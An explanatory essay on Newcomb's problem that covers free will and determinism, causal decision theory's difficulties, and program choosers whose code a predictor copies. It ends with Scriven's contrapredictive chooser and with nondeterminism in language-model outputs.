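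Yudkowsky also asks what it could mean to change the future. An egg changes when it is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight, but next Tuesday happens only once and has no earlier version to differ from. Only our prediction of it changes. The past is just as fixed, yet people readily say that someone freely chose cereal this morning. If being fixed were enough to rule out freedom, nobody could ever have acted freely.

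An incompatibilist, who thinks determinism rules out free choice, can accept nearly all of this. Yudkowsky shows that a determined outcome can depend on deliberation, but the incompatibilist thinks free choice also requires that the same past and laws leave the chooser more than one possible act. Neither the creature by the cliff nor the player in the dwarfs' game has such alternatives, and calling the creature's computation "choice" won't persuade someone who thinks choice requires them. The cereal example doesn't help much either, because an incompatibilist will say this morning's choice was free only if it was undetermined when the person made it.

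Newcomb's problem requires only that the chooser's own reasoning can settle the choice, which is less than incompatibilists require for free choice. To show that determinism removes the problem, an incompatibilist would have to show that a determined chooser cannot even compare the options sensibly.

### Can a causal decision theorist believe in determinism?

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues for something close to this in a 2010 blog post. He imagines Fred, who cares only about the chooser's interests and knows everything except what the chooser will do and what that choice will cause. According to Pruss, causal decision theory rests on the idea that people should make the choice Fred would be most pleased to hear about. On this view, the chooser should take one box rather than two exactly when, given everything Fred knows, the expected payoff conditional on one-boxing is higher than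 the expected payoff conditional on two-boxing.

Under determinism, K includes a past and a set of laws that together fix the choice. If they fix one-boxing, K and two-boxing cannot both be true, and an expected payoff given an impossible condition is undefined. One of the two options therefore always lacks an expected payoff to compare. Pruss concludes that causal decision theory requires agents to disbelieve in determinism. On his view, people in a deterministic world can choose rationally only if they are wrong about the basic structure of reality. He adds that if rational choice doesn't require such an error, determinism is false.

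Yudkowsky accepts that every option except the one the agent will take is impossible, and he describes deliberating as imagining impossible worlds without yet knowing which ones are impossible. Many causal decision theorists use a different method to give both options a defined value. Following David Lewis, they ask what would happen if the chooser acted differently, and answer by imagining a world with the same past up to about the moment of choice, followed by a tiny violation of the actual laws of nature.

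The tiny violation also causes a problem. Arif Ahmed devised a bet that in effect adds a monetary stake to Drescher's example of the raised hand. The chooser is certain that determinism is true, and P now stands for the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws lead to the chooser's arm staying down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
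| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Nothing the chooser does now can affect P, and raising the arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so standard causal decision theory recommends raising it. But anyone who raises the arm shows that P is false and loses $1, while anyone who keeps it down wins $1. Winning the $10 prize would require raising the arm when P is true, which would violate the laws of nature.

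In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) considers someone who cares only about telling the truth and is confident of a deterministic theory. If asked whether the theory is true, they should surely say "yes". But suppose the theory is true and they are going to say "yes". On Lewis's account, if they had said "no", the laws would have been slightly different, so the theory would have been false and "no" would have been correct. Elga has difficulty finding a single way of imagining alternatives that avoids this result and still recommends two-boxing.

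Some causal decision theorists reply that such cases are not real decisions. Jordan Howard Sobel wrote that an agent facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both acts are open. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that this reasoning would apply to every choice a determinist makes, including whether to carry an umbrella. James Joyce's more careful version applies only when the payoffs depend on what the past and the laws determine. Sandgren and Williamson answer that people in such cases still don't know what they will do, and that some of their options are clearly better than others.

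Their own proposal keeps causal decision theory, but before calculating, the chooser discards any outcome that she is certain would break the laws. In Ahmed's bet this removes the $10 win and the $10 loss, leaving a $1 loss for raising the arm and a $1 win for keeping it down. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a determinist knows that some outcomes would break the laws but not which ones, so she discards nothing and takes both boxes. But if Schmidt's player is certain that the laws guarantee a correct forecast, the rule removes the outcomes £0 and £1,001,000, and leaving the £1,000 alone is better.

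In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives a case where this rule fails. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each act could win or lose without breaking any law, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule discards nothing. Raising the arm then looks better, since it wins in every case where keeping it down would, and in others too. But a determinist knows that P is false if she raises her arm, so she wins only with heads, 40% of the time. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins with tails, 60% of the time.

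Kment instead proposes holding fixed everything the decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and judging each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. This answers Pruss, because the calculation never pairs an act with a past that rules it out. The drawback is that a determinist judges the two acts against different possible pasts, which changes the advice about the boxes.

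Kment considers a predictor who is right 99% of the time and a chooser who thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. If she is certain that nothing beforehand determines her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that something does, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in evidential decision theory. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two values for each act. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more in the determined case and only $1,000 less in the undetermined one, so if both acts get the same weights, a weight of about 0.1% on determinism is enough to favour one-boxing.

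The values also jump. A chooser who is certain that the past gives one of the acts a 99.99% chance should still take both boxes, but if she becomes certain that the past settles the act, she should take one. Kment defends this by saying that when she judges an act, she assumes the past allows it. If the past settles her choice, assuming that it allows one-boxing means assuming that she will one-box, which is strong evidence that the opaque box is full. If the past leaves even a tiny chance of either act, it allows both, so the assumption gives her no evidence about the box. This explains the jump, but it is still odd for a million-dollar decision to depend on a difference that no experiment could detect.

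Kment takes no side on whether a determined choice is free. He holds that a player who is certain the dwarfs' forecast must be right should leave the £1,000 on the table, as Schmidt recommends. His reason does not involve any influence on the past.

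## When the chooser is a program and the predictor has its code

Schmidt's dwarfs need extraordinary instruments to forecast one person's choice. If the chooser is a computer program, the predictor needs only a copy of the file. Suppose the program is deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, and suppose it always halts, meaning that it eventually gives an answer. The predictor then does the following:

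1. Copy the program and the description of the game that it will receive as input.
2. Run the copy on that input and wait for its answer.
3. Put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the answer is "one box", and leave the box empty if the answer is "both".
4. Seal the box and run the original on the same input.

The original gives the same answer as the copy, so the forecast is right every time. The predictor doesn't have to calculate faster than the chooser, because the original starts only after the copy has finished.

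This game has the three features that Mackie thought could never occur together. The original's own calculation produces its choice, nothing it does affects the sealed box, and it can have excellent reason to expect a correct forecast. The code is the common cause of the forecast and the choice. A one-line program that prints "one box" may not be choosing anything, but the same steps work, with a longer running time, for a program that compares the payoffs, weighs the arguments on both sides and acts on the better one.

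The halting condition is a real restriction because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish. The predictor can avoid this problem by allowing every chooser a fixed number of steps and treating any program that doesn't finish within that limit as a two-boxer.

### Two runs of Andy

Yudkowsky describes such a predictor, with a chooser called Andy. The experimenter copies Andy and his environment as they are at 7 a.m., runs the copy on a recording of the inputs, and fills the box according to what the copy chooses. The real Andy then gets the same recording, which must include every input that could affect him. Even a mind that uses randomness can be repeatable if it relies on a pseudo-random algorithm, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed series of numbers that looks random. The case refutes the claim that Newcomb's problem is logically impossible,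 as Yudkowsky intended.

Andy's state at 7 a.m. is a common cause of both choices, but it differs from Fisher's hypothetical gene in one respect. If the gene were the only link between smoking and cancer, doctors who knew that a patient had it would learn nothing more about the cancer risk from the patient's smoking. But someone with a complete printout of Andy's state still wouldn't know what he was going to choose until they worked through the computation or found out what the copy chose. Yudkowsky therefore treats the computation itself, as well as the earlier physical state, as something the two runs have in common.

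Causal decision theory, by contrast, evaluates each act as if it were cut off from the source code that produces it, according to Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. It therefore sets the chance that the closed box is full at the base rate. If 30% of the programs in the game one-box, a program that follows the theory might put that chance at 30% whichever act it is evaluating. It then takes both boxes, but the predictor's copy has already done the same, so the closed box is empty. The predictor is right about the program whether or not this result is a fault in the theory.

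In his 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with free access to its own source code can easily commit itself in advance. If a two-boxing AI realizes that it might face the game, it will rewrite itself to take one box. Causal decision theorists can agree, provided the AI does this before the predictor (Omega in the post) examines it. Mackie gave the same advice to a chooser who can still shape their own character. A predictor that runs a copy of the program works whether or not the program can edit itself, because if the program would rewrite itself halfway through the game, the copy does so at the same point.

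### Programs that toss coins

Now let the program use genuine randomness. It one-boxes with probability q, and the copy makes its own independent draw. The two runs agree when both one-box or both two-box, which has probability

q² + (1 − q)².

At q = 0.9 this is 0.82, and at q = 0.5 it is only 0.5. The predictor is no longer infallible, but the chooser gains nothing from that. In a 2006 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson works out the average payoff:

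1,000,000q² + 1,001,000q(1 − q) + 1,000(1 − q)² = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q).

The terms on the left cover one-boxing with a full box, two-boxing with a full box, and two-boxing with an empty box. The remaining case, one-boxing with an empty box, pays nothing. The average is $500,500 at q = 0.5 and $900,100 at q = 0.9, and it is highest at q = 1, where the program always takes one box.

Levi's point about overall accuracy also applies to the 82%. Once q is fixed, the two draws are independent, so the box is full 90% of the time whichever way the original's draw comes out, and the result of that draw is no evidence about the money. The two runs share only q, so the choice that matters is the choice of q. As Boaz, one of Aaronson's readers, put it, the chooser is free to pick which circuit to run but then has to give that circuit to the predictor.

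The sum also depends on the predictor drawing its forecast at random. If it always forecast the likelier choice instead, the box would always be full for a program with q = 0.51, which would still take both boxes 49% of the time and average $1,000,490. To prevent this, the predictor could copy the program's random draw or leave the box empty for any program that randomizes.

If the program gets its randomness from a pseudo-random algorithm, a copy with the same seed will make the same choice. The predictor can also record a list of truly random numbers and give it to both the copy and the original. The two can still choose differently if the original reads a quantum device at the moment of choice, because the device hasn't yet produced those numbers when the copy runs.

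### When the chooser can see the money

In the transparent-box version, the chooser sees whether the large box is full before choosing. The predictor therefore has to consider the chooser's policy, which specifies what the chooser would do if the large box were full and what it would do if it were empty. There are four possible policies, since the chooser can take one box or both in each case. A full box is a correct forecast if the chooser would take one box on seeing it full, and an empty box is a correct forecast if the chooser would take both on seeing it empty.

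| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Is filling the box a correct forecast? | Is leaving it empty a correct forecast? | Result under Drescher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Yes | No | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | No | Yes | Empty, $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Yes | Yes | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | No | No | Empty, $0 |

Even a predictor who knows the last policy perfectly can't correctly forecast the actual choice, because the chooser does the opposite of whatever forecast the box's contents represent. Under the third policy, by contrast, either forecast would be correct, so the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

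Drescher uses a rule that avoids both problems. The predictor simulates the chooser seeing that the large box is full, and fills the real one only if the simulated chooser takes the large box alone. This simulation has a definite result for all four policies. A chooser with the last policy takes both boxes in the simulation, so the predictor leaves the real box empty. The chooser then takes the empty box alone and gets nothing. The prediction is still correct, because the rule requires the predictor to be right only about what the chooser would do with a full box.

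### A chooser that runs the predictor

Closing the box hides the money, but a chooser might still work out the forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that this makes some choices unpredictable in principle. His chooser is "contrapredictive", meaning that proving the predictor wrong matters more to them than anything else at stake. The chooser also knows everything the predictor knows and can calculate what follows from it before the deadline. Applied to the boxes, the proof is short:

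1. Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the chooser will take one box.
2. The chooser has the same information, and works out that the predictor expects one-boxing.
3. The chooser takes both boxes to prove the predictor wrong.
4. So the chooser does not take one box, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning rules out a correct forecast of two-boxing. Scriven concluded that, given the information, the predictor must forecast wrongly or not at all. He thought a computer could easily meet these conditions, since contrariness is simple to program. On his view, determinism lets us explain the choice exactly afterwards but doesn't guarantee that anyone could have predicted it.

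A chooser who works out that the closed box is empty can falsify the forecast only by taking that box alone, which means giving up $1,000. Someone who cares only about money would not do this, so the predictor can safely leave the box empty for them.

For the chooser who does care more about defiance, David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in the proof in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). The proof assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish calculating, but how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. When both are programs, the predictor runs the chooser's code, which runs the predictor's code, which runs the chooser's code again, and without a limit neither ever gives an answer.

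When both programs can run for only a limited number of steps, the one that can run longer has the advantage. Suppose the chooser stops calculating after a million steps and takes both boxes by default. A predictor with ten million steps can simulate the whole calculation, including the default choice, and correctly leave the box empty. If the predictor instead stops after a million steps and leaves the box empty by default, a chooser with ten million steps can run the predictor's code to the end, find that the box is empty, and take only that box, which makes the prediction wrong.

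Lewis and Richardson accept that, for any given predictor, some possible chooser can defeat it. But Scriven needed a chooser who could defeat every possible predictor, and that does not follow, because for any given chooser, some more powerful predictor can forecast the choice. They also considered giving the chooser unlimited time. The predictor could then have unlimited time too, so either both would finish calculating, which is the assumption in dispute, or both would calculate forever. They saw no reason to accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

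The common suggestion that the predictor reverse its forecast doesn't help when the chooser can reproduce the whole calculation. The chooser then does the opposite of the final forecast, no matter how many times the predictor has reversed it.

Extra computing power doesn't help the predictor either if it has to commit to a forecast that the chooser can read before choosing. Suppose the predictor seals the box at noon, and at one o'clock the chooser reads the forecast and does the opposite. Any forecast the predictor makes will then be wrong, however fast it is.

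The sequence can still be deterministic. An observer outside the game, whose forecast the chooser cannot learn, could foresee both the predictor's mistake and the chooser's response. Scriven conceded that a chooser can prove wrong at most one fewer predictor than there are options. With two options, a chooser who defies one predictor does what a second predictor with the opposite forecast would have predicted.

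An infallible predictor must therefore keep the chooser from obtaining its forecast, as Schmidt's dwarfs do. A step limit can ensure this when the chooser is a program. The ordinary game, in which the predictor runs a copy of the chooser's code, also meets this condition and involves no contradiction.

### Copying a person

People are harder to copy than programs, but Aaronson argues that a predictor of people would need something close to a copy anyway, because a chooser can base the decision on anything. For example, a chooser might count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", three details from a childhood memory, get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation that amounts to a second copy of the chooser, since a predictor who could foresee that choice could foresee almost anything else about the person.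 He says the chooser should take one box because they can't tell whether they are the original or the copy.

A reader called Wolfgang objected that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes the person takes, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson's reply is partly a matter of definition, since he counts as a copy anything that predicts a person as well as that person could. Wolfgang's objection is good if the predictor only has to be reliable. Neal's predictor uses group statistics rather than a copy of anyone, and few people would choose their boxes by counting letters.

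In the same discussion, Aaronson mentions that physics might prevent the copying. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can exactly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. If a person's choice depends on the exact quantum state of their brain, a predictor may be unable to duplicate the chooser. Nobody knows whether choices depend on such fine detail.

Randomness in the brain would not remove the problem. As Aaronson notes, the predictor needs only the probabilities of the choices, as with the program that tosses coins. A rougher scan might estimate these probabilities well enough for a reliable predictor. At most, the theorem rules out an infallible predictor of people. It does not apply to program code, which consists of ordinary bits that anyone can copy exactly.

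### Language models as choosers

Today's AI systems raise a practical version of the question, because they are programs but can give different answers to the same input. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same answer.

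In practice, a language model often gives different answers when it is run repeatedly on the same input. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs of gpt-4o-mini and 9% of runs of llama3.1-8b, both older models. Slightly changing the input raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

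Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation to other people's requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers for each request. The tiny differences that result can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

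The server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests gives the same results, but an individual user doesn't know what everyone else is asking. After Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. *GYROval* reports that deterministic settings reduce the server's throughput by about a third. Outputs also diverge when the hardware, software or numerical precision changes, as Yuan et al. (2025) measured in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A predictor who wants exact agreement should therefore run the copy on the same kind of machine with the same settings.

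These studies count differences in wording, but a model can word its reasoning differently and still make the same choice. A predictor only has to get the choice right, and a reliable one can sometimes be wrong. If the choice varies, the predictor can run the copy many times to estimate q. Variation matters most when the model is close to undecided, because one different token early in its reasoning could then lead it to the other option.

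The predictor has to run the model because there is no general way to read the model's choice from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Someone who has the weights can load them, give the model the rules of the game and see what it chooses. Prediction is less reliable for people who use a model through a company's servers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies make unannounced changes that alter the outputs over time, so the model that makes the choice may differ from the one the predictor tested.

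Even an exact copy on an identical machine can predict the wrong choice if the original receives information the copy didn't have. Suppose an AI agent with internet access takes one box if the last digit of a share price is even at the moment of choice, and both boxes if it is odd. A copy that ran an hour earlier received a different price, so its choice matches the original's only about half the time. The predictor can prevent this by cutting the agent off from live information, or by giving both runs the same recorded price, as Yudkowsky's experimenter does with Andy.
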